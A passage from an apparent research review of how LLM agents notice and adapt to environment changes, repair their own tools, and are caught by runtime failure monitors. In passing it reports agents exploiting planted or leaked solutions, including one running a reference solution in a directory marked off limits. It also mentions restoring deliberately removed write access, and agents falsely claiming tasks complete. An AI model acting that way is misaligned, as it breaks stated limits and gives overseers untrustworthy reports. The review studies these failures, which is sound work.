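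To test this objection, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery, in attempts where they never used the solution. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent called the solution untrustworthy. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. Usually they did not mention the solution, and the share of attempts with no mention ranged from 50.0% for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench to 99.6% for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld. In most of the remaining attempts, agents mentioned the solution and moved on. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed `solution` among the available apps and then started looking for contacts in the phone app.

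The judge had no category for worries about cheating. It would probably have classified an agent that voiced one as preferring its own approach, so stated worries explain few of the missed opportunities. This analysis could not detect an unstated habit of skipping answer keys.

The results for different file names are better evidence against a habit of avoiding cheating. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of attempts when it was in a file called `README.md`, compared with 37.1% for `solution.sh`. The name `README.md` does not suggest an answer key, so a wish to avoid cheating cannot easily explain why the agent used that file hardly more often. On SWE-Bench, a file named `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` did no better than `SOLUTION.sh` (7.0% against 8.4%). But the `README.md` result also weakens the claim that agents ignore solutions, because an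 agent that never opens the file does not know that it contains one.

Agents used the solutions more often when prompted. On Terminal-Bench, a message sent when agents discovered the solution file, asking whether any observation might be relevant to the task, raised interaction with the file from 37.1% to 53.3%. An instruction to run the file raised interaction to 95.0% and success to 81.7%. The agents were therefore able to use the file, but they may have otherwise left it alone because using it seemed like cheating. The results can't rule this out, since an instruction to run a file also gives permission to use it.

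Suspicion of a trap is therefore an unlikely explanation, and avoiding cheating is probably not the main one on Terminal-Bench. Avoiding cheating is harder to rule out on AppWorld, where the gap was largest, because the researchers did not try other names for the command there.

Some newer models do use solutions they find. In a run from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Kimi K3 found a reference solution in a directory that a README marked as off limits, wrote "JACKPOT!" and planned to run it to get the correct output. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that SWE-Bench-Pro's test environments accidentally included later versions of each project, with the fixes. Removing those versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, while most other models' rates changed little. Neither paper reports what share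 of the solutions they found models used, so these figures can't be compared with interaction rates. Both papers still show that Engländer and colleagues' results should not be extended to all current agents.

Interaction is also an imperfect measure of curiosity. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, and chooses actions partly for what they will teach it. An agent that opens every file out of routine would score well on interaction@$k$ without having found anything unexpected. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest having the agent state a prediction before it acts and scoring that prediction against the result. Such a test would also help detect anomalies, because the agent would have an explicit expectation to compare with the result.

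### Breaking one assumption of a working strategy

An agent can ignore a solution and still succeed if it can do the task another way, but it fails if it ignores a change that breaks its plan. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) creates such changes with a pipeline called AGNI, which takes a strategy that works, finds an assumption behind it, and makes that assumption false while keeping the task solvable. Cao and colleagues changed environments in a similar way, but their programs ran without a model monitoring them, whereas the agent in Singh and colleagues' experiment reads the result of every command.

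Suppose a task requires the agent to produce a file, and a successful strategy writes it to the directory `/workspace`. The pipeline then works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The pipeline drops the task unless at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what the strategy takes for granted, for example that `/workspace` is writable.
3. It proposes changes that would make an assumption false, such as making `/workspace` read-only. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
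4. It implements a change and writes an adapted reference solution, which might begin by restoring write access. The pipeline keeps the change only if the adapted solution passes and the original reference solution fails.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must include a real response to the change, and no attempt may involve reward hacking.

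The instruction and the grader stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The final test sets contain 345 pairs of original and changed tasks. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

Success on these tasks is not always desirable. In the case of the read-only directory, restoring write access counts as adaptation, but in a real system somebody may have removed that access on purpose. Singh and colleagues note that their evaluation does not establish whether an agent's behaviour is safe.

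### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues compare three success rates: $P_{\text{base}}$ on the original tasks, $P_{\text{novel}}$ on the changed tasks, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ on the changed tasks when the instruction discloses the change. The adaptation gap is the performance lost to the change, and the recovery fraction is the share of that loss that disclosure restores:

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

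For example, if an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones and 81% after disclosure, its adaptation gap is 30 points and its recovery fraction is 0.7.

The table shows success rates on the set with the easiest original tasks, ET-eval, and the gaps on two others.

| Model | ET-eval: original | ET-eval: changed | Gap, ET-eval | Gap, TB-Lite | Gap, TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
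| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, but a model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original ET-eval tasks and 12 points lower on the changed ones. The drop in percentage points can understate the decline of a model that solved few of the original tasks. Mistral-Large-3 dropped 14.3 points on TB-2, from 21.1% to 6.9%, which means it lost two thirds of its successes.

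GPT-5.5's results are hard to compare with the others. The pipeline kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve in both versions, which favours it, but the changes target assumptions from its own strategies, which works against it. The changes still affected the other models, which encountered the altered part of the environment in 91 to 98% of attempts.

Adding text that described the change, without suggesting a response, recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore comes from agents having to work out the change during the task. The rest probably reflects the extra difficulty of the changed task, so the adaptation gap somewhat overstates how much performance agents lose by failing to notice or understand a change.

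Singh and colleagues varied reasoning effort for three models, and more effort helped two of them. GPT-5.4-mini went from 41.5% on changed tasks with low effort to 61.9% with high effort, while Kimi-2.6 did best with medium effort.

### From recognising a change to revising the plan

Telling agents about a change cannot show where they fail when they are not told, so Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on changed ET-eval tasks. An agent recognises a change if it treats evidence of it as unexpected, diagnoses it if it identifies what has changed, and revises its strategy if a new approach gets past the obstacle.

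| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Retried a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |

GPT-5.5 solved twice as many of the changed tasks as Grok-4.20, but recognition cannot explain the gap because the two models recognised changes equally often. Grok-4.20 fell behind mainly at diagnosing the changes it had recognised. After retrying a failed approach, it retried again at the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

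These labels have limits. A run counts as revised only if the new approach worked, so the revision label partly measures success. Recognition and diagnosis are counted only when the agent visibly engages with the change, which may undercount them in models that write little, possibly including Grok-4.20, which ran in a non-reasoning mode. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs. The difference in retries is less affected by these problems, because a repeated command is visible whatever the agent writes.

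Diagnosis appears to matter even when an agent finds a way past the obstacle. For every model, agents succeeded more often when they revised after a diagnosis than when they revised without one (64% of runs against 20% for Grok-4.20, and 96% against 68% for GPT-5.5). This is a correlation, and some changes may be easier both to diagnose and to overcome. Still, it fits the weak link between noticing a fault and recovering from it in Kraishan's trials, since an agent can notice a fault without knowing what to fix.

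Individual runs show different ways to fail:

- **No diagnosis of a visible anomaly.** A task called for three files, one for each software release in a table. The changed table repeated its header row, so GPT-OSS-120B's script created a fourth file. The agent blamed a blank line, tried to delete a file that did not exist, saw that there were still four files, and declared the task complete.
- **Suspicion without a new test.** Log files used a different text encoding, so searches for words such as "ERROR" found nothing. GPT-5.5 noticed that the zeros were suspicious, repeated the same kind of search, and concluded that the words were absent. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes and solved the task.
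- **A tool's status accepted over its content.** Kimi-2.6 had to restore an updated biography from a project's history. The version-control program Git automatically reused an old decision and kept the old text. The agent read the old text but saved it anyway, because Git reported the conflict as resolved.
- **Evidence never collected.** GPT-5.5 built a web service that would crash on startup because of a changed setting. It checked that the finished file existed but never launched it.

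Only the Git case resembles over-trust in a tool, and humans wrote that tool. In the last case, the agent had no contrary evidence, although running one command would have produced some.

Agents also fail to act on evidence of errors that nobody planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude did the labelling. The 88% overstates how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent used contrary evidence and then succeeded. In research tasks, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary results in only 26%.

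*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) suggests one mechanism, which it calls belief inertia. It examined 100 cases from the household simulation ALFWorld in which an agent's reasoning neglected a new observation, and tested the agent's belief about the relevant fact at several points. The agent began with no strong view, formed a confident but wrong belief after acting, and kept it after the observation arrived. Because all 100 cases involved neglect, they illustrate belief inertia but can't establish how common it is.

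### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could improve adaptation. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 command-line tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. In some runs, half of the tasks had changed environments. These were either changed versions of the tasks in the other half (the "paired" set) or different tasks (the "unpaired" set). The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows the share of its original performance that each model kept on changed tasks.

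| Training | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half changed, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, half changed, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| GRPO, paired, with action labels | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

GRPO on ordinary tasks seems to have improved the model's general competence without changing its ability to adapt. The adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, which taken alone would mean the model got worse at adapting, but the share kept did not change. Training on changed environments more than doubled that share.

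ECHO differs from plain GRPO training only in that it also trains the model to predict what the terminal will return. Singh and colleagues group it with ordinary training as a method that does not close the gap, but it nearly doubled the share kept without any changed environments. This fits Amayuelas and colleagues' emphasis on prediction, although nobody tested whether the model uses such predictions to detect changes.

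The action labels in the last row require the model to mark each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding them only at test time raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with them raised it to 37.9%. Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was less useful. With one reward for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, the model followed 88.2% of failures with a diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The model learned to produce the rewarded steps, but they did not help it solve the tasks.

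It is unclear how far these gains extend. The same pipeline generated the training and test changes, so the model may have partly learned what kinds of change to expect. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, paired training raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The results are nevertheless more encouraging than Engländer and colleagues' three failed attempts. A likely reason is that those attempts trained the model to imitate examples, whereas Singh and colleagues rewarded success on tasks where the usual strategy no longer worked.

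### Prior knowledge against the data

The assumption that a directory is writable comes from what a model learned in training about how computers usually behave. Such knowledge can also compete with evidence the agent has just collected. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this with 18 multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in individual cells. The agent received the data, wrote code to analyse them and chose an answer.

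For each question, Zhang and Li prepared versions of the data that kept the evidence intact, withdrew it or reversed it. One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data, and reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of another option, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7.

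Agents using three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with intact data, but 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Zhang and Li then took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the text and the data. For the Claude agents, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed (94% and 91%). With the names hidden, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Agents using two GPT models changed in the same way.

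| Model | Followed reversed evidence, names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 53% | 87% |

The agents could analyse the reversed data, so lack of skill does not explain why they so often rejected what the data showed. The most likely explanation is that prior knowledge competed with the data, although hiding the names also removed other cues to meaning. This explanation does not fit well with one comparison, in which runs on questions the model could answer without data followed reversed evidence slightly more often than other runs (62% against 57%). Prior knowledge should have made them follow it less often.

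Keeping the original answer was sometimes reasonable. In one reversed dataset, Sonnet 5 found that a gene typical of rods was most active in cones (both are light-sensitive cells in the eye). It correctly concluded that the column, which someone had tampered with, "looks mis-annotated", and it answered from known biology. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary in 67% of runs, only slightly more often than other reversals.

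The agent's own code analysed the file correctly, but the agent set the result aside in favour of what it already believed, which is close to the opposite of over-trusting a tool. Many agents also showed that they had noticed the problem. Only 13% of runs that kept the original answer after a reversal reported that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of runs that followed the reversal.

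The answer format partly explains why the agents failed to act when evidence was missing. After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was not in the dataset and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The question required a choice, and the other options were poor. When Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and in none with intact data. With the evidence withdrawn, the credit they received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%.

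## Agents that repair their tools while they work

The agents in the last few experiments rarely had a tool worth repairing, because each task was short and ended after one attempt. On longer tasks, a faulty tool keeps wasting time, and some systems prompt the agent to revise its tools as it works. The records from these systems contain many successful repairs and some faults that went uncorrected for hours.

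### A question after every step

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that starts each software issue with only a command line and can write scripts to use as tools. After each result from the environment, the harness adds a short message asking the agent to review its steps and decide whether a new or revised tool would help. Xia and colleagues found that the agent needed this reminder to produce tools suited to the issue.

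One of these tools, an editor the agent wrote, prints a warning when the text to be replaced isn't in the file. The standard command `sed` changes nothing in that case and still reports success. Self-written tools can therefore give an agent more evidence than the supplied ones, although the invoice routine in the first section gave it less.

On SWE-bench Verified, four models solved 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points more issues than in the same harness without tool creation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70.6% to 75.4%, and its average cost per issue rose from $0.56 to $0.68. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of repairing tools from the benefits of creating them or stopping to reflect. According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, changing tools this early lets the agent use fresh evidence, but that evidence may be incomplete. Waiting allows broader testing but delays reuse.

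### Gemini Plays Pokémon

A role-playing video game gives an agent far more time to revise its tools. In *Pokémon*, the player explores a map, solves puzzles and fights battles over many hours. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which Google's Gemini models completed *Pokémon Blue*, *Yellow Legacy* and *Crystal* in 2025.

For Blue, people watched the agent play and repaired its harness by hand, adding specialist helpers such as a route finder. From Yellow Legacy onward, they removed the specialists and gave the model "meta-tools" for building its own. The model could use these to define a sub-agent (a separate model call with its own instructions for one kind of job), run code, save new tools and edit a notepad. It built route finders and battle advisers without being asked, but people kept revising the main instructions and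 the basic tools.

Karten and colleagues counted how often the model created, changed or deleted tools and sub-agents during the Yellow Legacy run. The changes continued throughout the run and centred on a few components for navigation and battles. During the final series of battles, the instructions for the battle adviser grew, shrank and grew again over 14 recorded versions. The model then split them into a main adviser and several named checks. The model reached the last opponent four times and won on the fourth.

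These records show that the agent revised its tools after writing them. They are weaker evidence that the revisions helped, because there was no matching run in which the model had to keep its first versions. Some of the agent's progress may also have come from attempting the same battles many times.

### The same call 842 times

The same run contains the clearest case of an agent clinging to a tool it had written. The agent wanted to fly to the Power Plant but kept overshooting it in a menu. It deleted an older menu tool, wrote a new one called `fly_menu_navigator`, and saved a note to itself to "trust its output".

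The harness ran a tool of this kind only if the agent's list of buttons to press contained the word "tool". The agent wrote "Down" instead, so the harness ignored the tool, pressed Down and reported no error. The agent recorded that the tool had run and had recommended Down. The agent sent the same call 842 times during a loop that lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

Mandatory self-assessments did not end the loop. In one, the agent listed confirmation bias and its untested assumption about the Power Plant as risks, then said it would use the tool again. It stopped only after noticing that the cursor had returned to its starting town. It then correctly concluded that the Power Plant was not a flight destination and set off on foot.

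Karten and colleagues call this "feedback blindness" and attribute it to the agent's assumption that its new tool worked. The saved note makes over-trust a more plausible explanation here than in most of the earlier cases. But the tool never ran, so the agent trusted its own account of the call. The harness helped to hide the mistake by not reporting that no tool had run.

Correcting the call might not have been enough either, because the destination did not exist. The menu lists only towns, so if each press moved the cursor, the agent should have cycled through the list many times before it drew the right conclusion. Karten and colleagues don't explain why it took so long, but they report more generally that the agent mostly wrote new tools during the first 50 to 200 turns of a difficulty. After about 500 turns without progress, they found, it stopped writing tools and repeated itself.

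### False assumptions in Pokémon Crystal

In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Joel Zhang, who ran the project with Karten and colleagues, also raced the two models through Crystal in the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest difference came at a lighthouse whose floors have pits. Gemini 3 Pro first treated the pits as dangerous, but after running out of safer ideas it stepped into one and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to its bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the badge for that part of the game.

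The agent was stuck for days on another puzzle, with switches and shutters, because it had skipped a conversation containing the missing hint. Zhang gives another possible cause, which is that the harness told the model to ignore what it already knew about the game. In alphabetting's online discussion of the post, a reader quotes Zhang as saying that the model usually gave the right solution when asked about the puzzle separately. Zhang concludes that the instruction can mask knowledge from training. Zhang and Li's gene experiments showed models favouring prior knowledge over data. The instruction was meant to prevent that, but here it probably made the puzzle harder.

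Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*, a summary of the race, describes two more loops. Gemini 3 Pro lost hours because it assumed the in-game radio used the left and right buttons, but the radio used up and down. In a boulder puzzle, the data the harness took from the game's memory did not show which boulders had fallen. The agent escaped that loop by checking the screenshot, which showed the fallen boulders. It also often sent tool calls with wrong parameters, but generally corrected them.

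A second source of evidence ended the boulder loop, while the agent in the Power Plant loop kept relying on its own record of what the tool had done. This comparison rests on anecdotes, though. Each model played Crystal only once in the race, so luck could explain part of even the large difference between the two models.

### A reviewer on a schedule

In the Blue run, a person reading the record had decided what to repair. Continual Harness, the system that gives Karten and colleagues' paper its name, hands this job to a model call named the Refiner. The agent starts with a picture of the screen, a text map of the visible area and the game's buttons. After a warm-up period, the Refiner reads the most recent stretch of play every fixed number of steps. It looks for signs of failure, which include walking in loops, failed tool calls, stalled goals and missed chances to explore. It then makes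 four passes:

1. It rewrites the main instructions in light of the failures.
2. It creates sub-agents for jobs that keep recurring, changes those that failed, and deletes those that have not been useful.
3. It turns successful sequences into skills and repairs code that raised errors.
4. It adds missing facts to memory, updates old ones, and lowers the priority of notes about places the agent has left.

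The game continues from the same point, and the agent uses the revised harness at its next step. The Refiner uses the same model as the agent, so it adds no outside knowledge. However, it reads different material from the agent and doesn't have to choose a move.

The table compares a minimal harness, with no memory, skills or sub-agents, with Continual Harness on *Pokémon Emerald*. It gives the share of 31 milestones reached and the cost of the model calls. The Pro row shows runs in which Continual Harness started from scratch. The Flash row shows only runs that inherited a harness and kept refining it, because the other Flash runs varied more. The Flash-Lite row covers all variants.

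| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% for a similar or higher cost |

With the strongest model, the agent reached slightly more milestones for about 40% less money. With the weakest, every version of Continual Harness did worse than the minimal harness. Karten and colleagues conclude that the system needs a model that can properly use its parts. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that some weaker models made poor repairs when called back to their own programs.

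The comparison does not isolate the Refiner's effect, because the minimal harness also had no place to save skills or notes. A better test compares runs that inherited a finished harness and either froze it or kept refining it. With Pro on Emerald, both kinds of run reached 96 to 100% of the milestones for $110 to $140, so further refinement made little difference there.

Route-finding skills provide more direct evidence of repair. When Pro started from scratch, the best tenth of these skills initially produced routes nearly 50% longer than the ideal route. Early in the 24-hour run, this excess fell below 10% and stayed there, while skills in a frozen harness did not improve. Navigation is a favourable case because wasted steps are easy to count. Continual Harness remained weakest in dialogue-heavy areas and long battles, where the effects of a bad decision may not appear until much later.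 The system never used most of the skills it wrote.

Revision can also lead agents to replace tools that work. In *Pokémon Red*, agents that inherited a harness and kept refining it began to use new sub-agents, leaving the inherited ones with only 6.4% of sub-agent calls. The new ones had not been through the same repairs and succeeded less often. In their detailed results, Karten and colleagues report that these runs fell behind runs from scratch and eventually behind the minimal harness. In their main text, however, they say that these runs were more efficient than runs from scratch at every milestone. The effect of continued refinement on Red is therefore unclear.

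Karten (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Continual Harness*, applied the system to 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must discover the rules for themselves. The Refiner now reviewed the agent's work after a lost game or a completed level, as well as on a schedule. Each saved memory had a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule confirmed repeatedly. With the same Gemini model, Continual Harness scored 20.54% at a cost of $774, while Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions.

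The costs are not strictly comparable because the stopping rules differed. Continual Harness stopped playing a game once it had used more than five times as many actions on a level as a person needs, whereas Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness completed 64, but using so many actions lowered Hermes's score. Karten also acknowledges that misleading evidence can introduce errors into the harness's information about a game, and that the Refiner needs better ways to check evidence before it saves a lesson.

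### Whether the failure shown guides the repair

An agent may read about a failure, revise itself and improve without the failure having guided the revision. It may have made a change that would have helped anyway, or the system may have tried many changes and kept the lucky ones. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, separates these possibilities by checking whether a revision repairs the failure that prompted it more often than it repairs other failures. For one revision, the difference is

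$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\mathcal{F} \setminus \{e\}),$$

where $e$ is the failure shown, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all failures of the old version, and $Y$ is 1 for a repaired failure and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average over the other failures. If an agent has 20 failures and a revision repairs two of them, a failure chosen at random has a 10% chance of being one of the two. Failures shown to the editor should do better than this if the editor learns from them.

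He first applied this test to the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and creates new ones by editing old ones. The system usually picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random, and a reasoning model reads the log and proposes an improvement. Across 145 edits, the new agent repaired the chosen failure 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failures and 11.6% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test would very probably have detected a 10-percentage-point advantage for the chosen failures.

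An edit that helps with every failure equally is useful but scores zero on He's measure, and the reasoning model had instructions to propose something general. Information about the failure may also have been lost, because the coding agent that carried out the proposal never saw the failure. But the edits had little effect on average. In the main run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. He then simulated the run with edits that had no average effect, keeping the system's rules for choosing which agents to build on. The best simulated agents reached a median score of 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. A rising score can therefore come from selection among random changes, and is not enough to show that an agent learns from its failures.

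### A wrong diagnosis with the answer in view

He next gave small models more direct feedback. A model answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of written instructions, then saw one of its failures with the correct answer and rewrote the instructions. The feedback now had a clear effect, as 14 of the 27 revisions fixed the failure the model had seen, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

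Although the revisions responded to the right evidence, they lowered the overall score by 19 percentage points on average, because each one fixed about 10 answers and broke about 44. Many of the broken answers had the wrong format or ran out of space after the model rewrote the line that controlled length and layout.

The result was better when He planted faulty rules in the instructions, so that many failures had one cause. Revisions raised the score by 5.4 points. One planted rule was to round results to the nearest ten. In five of six cases, the model identified this rule as the cause of the failure, limited the rule and repaired the question.

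Another planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" when the expected answer was "5". None of 12 revisions removed the effect of this rule, and two stated it more firmly. In half of the cases, the model had all the evidence it needed but wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule. The revision request included an instruction to keep the rules about answer format, which might explain why the model kept this one. But even without that instruction, only one of 11 revisions solved the problem.

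A second study by He varied the feedback while keeping the target failure the same. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often when the feedback showed that failure than when it showed another failure of the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could be due to chance.

### Pointing the editor to the right function

In the part of He's study closest to self-made tools, an agent answered questions about an online shop by writing short programs. These programs called a library of helper functions, which the agent could edit. He planted three bugs in the library. One helper read only the first page of a customer's orders, another used the subtotal instead of the amount paid, and a third left out the last day of a period. The third bug changed no answers because a separate mistake by the agent masked it. The agent answered 59% of the questions correctly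 with the original library and 35% with the faulty one.

The agent could rewrite everything in half of the trials and edit only one part in the other half. That part was usually the helper that would change the result if it were corrected. Choosing it required knowledge of the bugs, which no real agent would have. The trials used both the original and the faulty library.

| Edit, with the relevant failure shown | Change in accuracy on held-out questions |
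|---|---|
| Rewrite of everything | +4.4 points |
| Edit of the right part only | +11.2 points |

Of 357 working rewrites, 186 left the agent unchanged. All 186 followed a real failure, though not always the one the study was measuring. The agent may have overvalued its own code, or it may have been unable to find the bug. The second explanation fits better, because the same agent made substantial changes once it knew where to look. However, the two conditions also gave it different tasks, and a model asked to edit one function may be less likely to return it unchanged for that reason alone.

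Relevant evidence still mattered after He pointed to the right place. These edits repaired 90% of the held-out questions affected by the bug when the feedback came from a related failure, but only 26% when it came from another kind of question. A different failure of the same kind was as useful as the target itself, presumably because the two shared a cause. Location alone helped more with written instructions than with code. When Qwen could edit only the arithmetic section, it repaired 65% of the questions affected by the rounding rule, even though the failure it saw had nothing to do with arithmetic. With the same feedback and freedom to rewrite everything, it repaired 8%. A strange rounding rule is probably easier to spot in a short text than a missing page of orders is in code.

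The advantage of a narrow edit may shrink when an agent can revise several times. In one experiment, Qwen revised the written instructions in loops of eight revisions, and each revision was kept only if it did not lower the score on a separate set of questions. For instructions with a planted rounding rule, accuracy rose by 14.5 points when Qwen rewrote everything and by 13.3 when it chose one section to edit. Neither loop noticeably improved the instructions without the planted rule.

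### The benefits and costs of reviewing the record

A scheduled review lets the model look at many steps together without having to choose the next one. In the Power Plant loop, each turn looked reasonable by itself because the agent had a reason for pressing Down. A reviewer looking at a hundred turns would have seen the same call a hundred times and no result from the tool. The agent also assessed its earlier steps, but it did so in the same turns in which it was pursuing its plan. A separate review can also save the repair so that later tasks can use it.

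Nobody has tested whether the Refiner would have ended that loop. The agent's record listed the tool as working, and a reviewer that relied on the record would have missed the fault. He's results suggest a further limit, since the agent often saw a failure but couldn't find its cause. An error in a skill's code points the Refiner to that skill, but a goal could stall because of any part of the harness or a false belief about the game.

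Reviews take time and money even when nothing is wrong, and a fault that begins between two reviews waits half the interval, on average, for the next one. Longer intervals reduce calls but leave faults in place longer. The results with Flash-Lite and the shop agent's narrow edits suggest that bad edits are the larger risk. The narrow edits broke about 5% of previously correct answers, while full rewrites, which often changed nothing, broke 0.3%.

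Testing each edit before adopting it reduces this damage. In an experiment by He, Phi-4-mini could try up to three rewrites and keep the first that did not lower its score on separate questions. This reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong from 14.0% to 9.6%. Continual Harness applies its edits at the next step without a comparable test. Adding one would be difficult in a game that never restarts, because the old and new versions of a tool would not be tested in the same situation.

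## Designing checks that call the agent back

A runtime check can call the agent as soon as something looks wrong, without waiting for a scheduled review. Its designer has to decide what to record, what to compare the record with, who writes the check, when it raises an alarm, and who receives it.

### What to record

An agent's own report that it has finished or failed is a poor way to detect failure, though it is the easiest thing to record. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one, which used qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 and never declared failure, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were wrong. A monitor that relied on the stronger agent to report failure would have missed all 71 of its failures.

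A second model reading the transcript may do no better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied an agent serving simulated customers in τ-bench, a benchmark that judges success by the final state of a database. A Mistral model that judged the transcripts called 99% of runs failures, and its confidence did not separate failed runs from successful ones (AUROC 0.43, where 0.5 is chance). A successful run could end with the same hand-off to a human as a failed one, so the transcript often didn't show whether the run had succeeded. A monitor that measured how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs reached an AUROC of 0.79, but transcript length alone reached 0.64.

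The record should therefore include whatever defines success, if the code can read it. The invoice routine would need to save the order's date and the invoice number, not just that each click worked. Even Cao and colleagues' one-line outcome rule caught most failures when the outcome was visible. If the outcome isn't visible, the code needs a second source to compare with, like the independent calls in the informed AppWorld programs.

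### Contracts learned from ordinary results

A check also needs a standard for what counts as normal. SkillGuard's environment contracts describe what a skill assumes about a service. *Outcome Monitors* describes a system that learns outcome contracts, which describe how the result of a tool call should look. It collects calls and results from 400 workflows that ran without faults, then looks for regularities that held every time. For example:

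- A field in the result repeats part of the request, such as a flight number (at least two examples).
- A number is always positive (at least three examples).
- A text field takes at most eight different values, such as currency codes (at least four examples).
- Two numbers follow one linear relation, $y = \alpha x + \beta$ (at least four examples).

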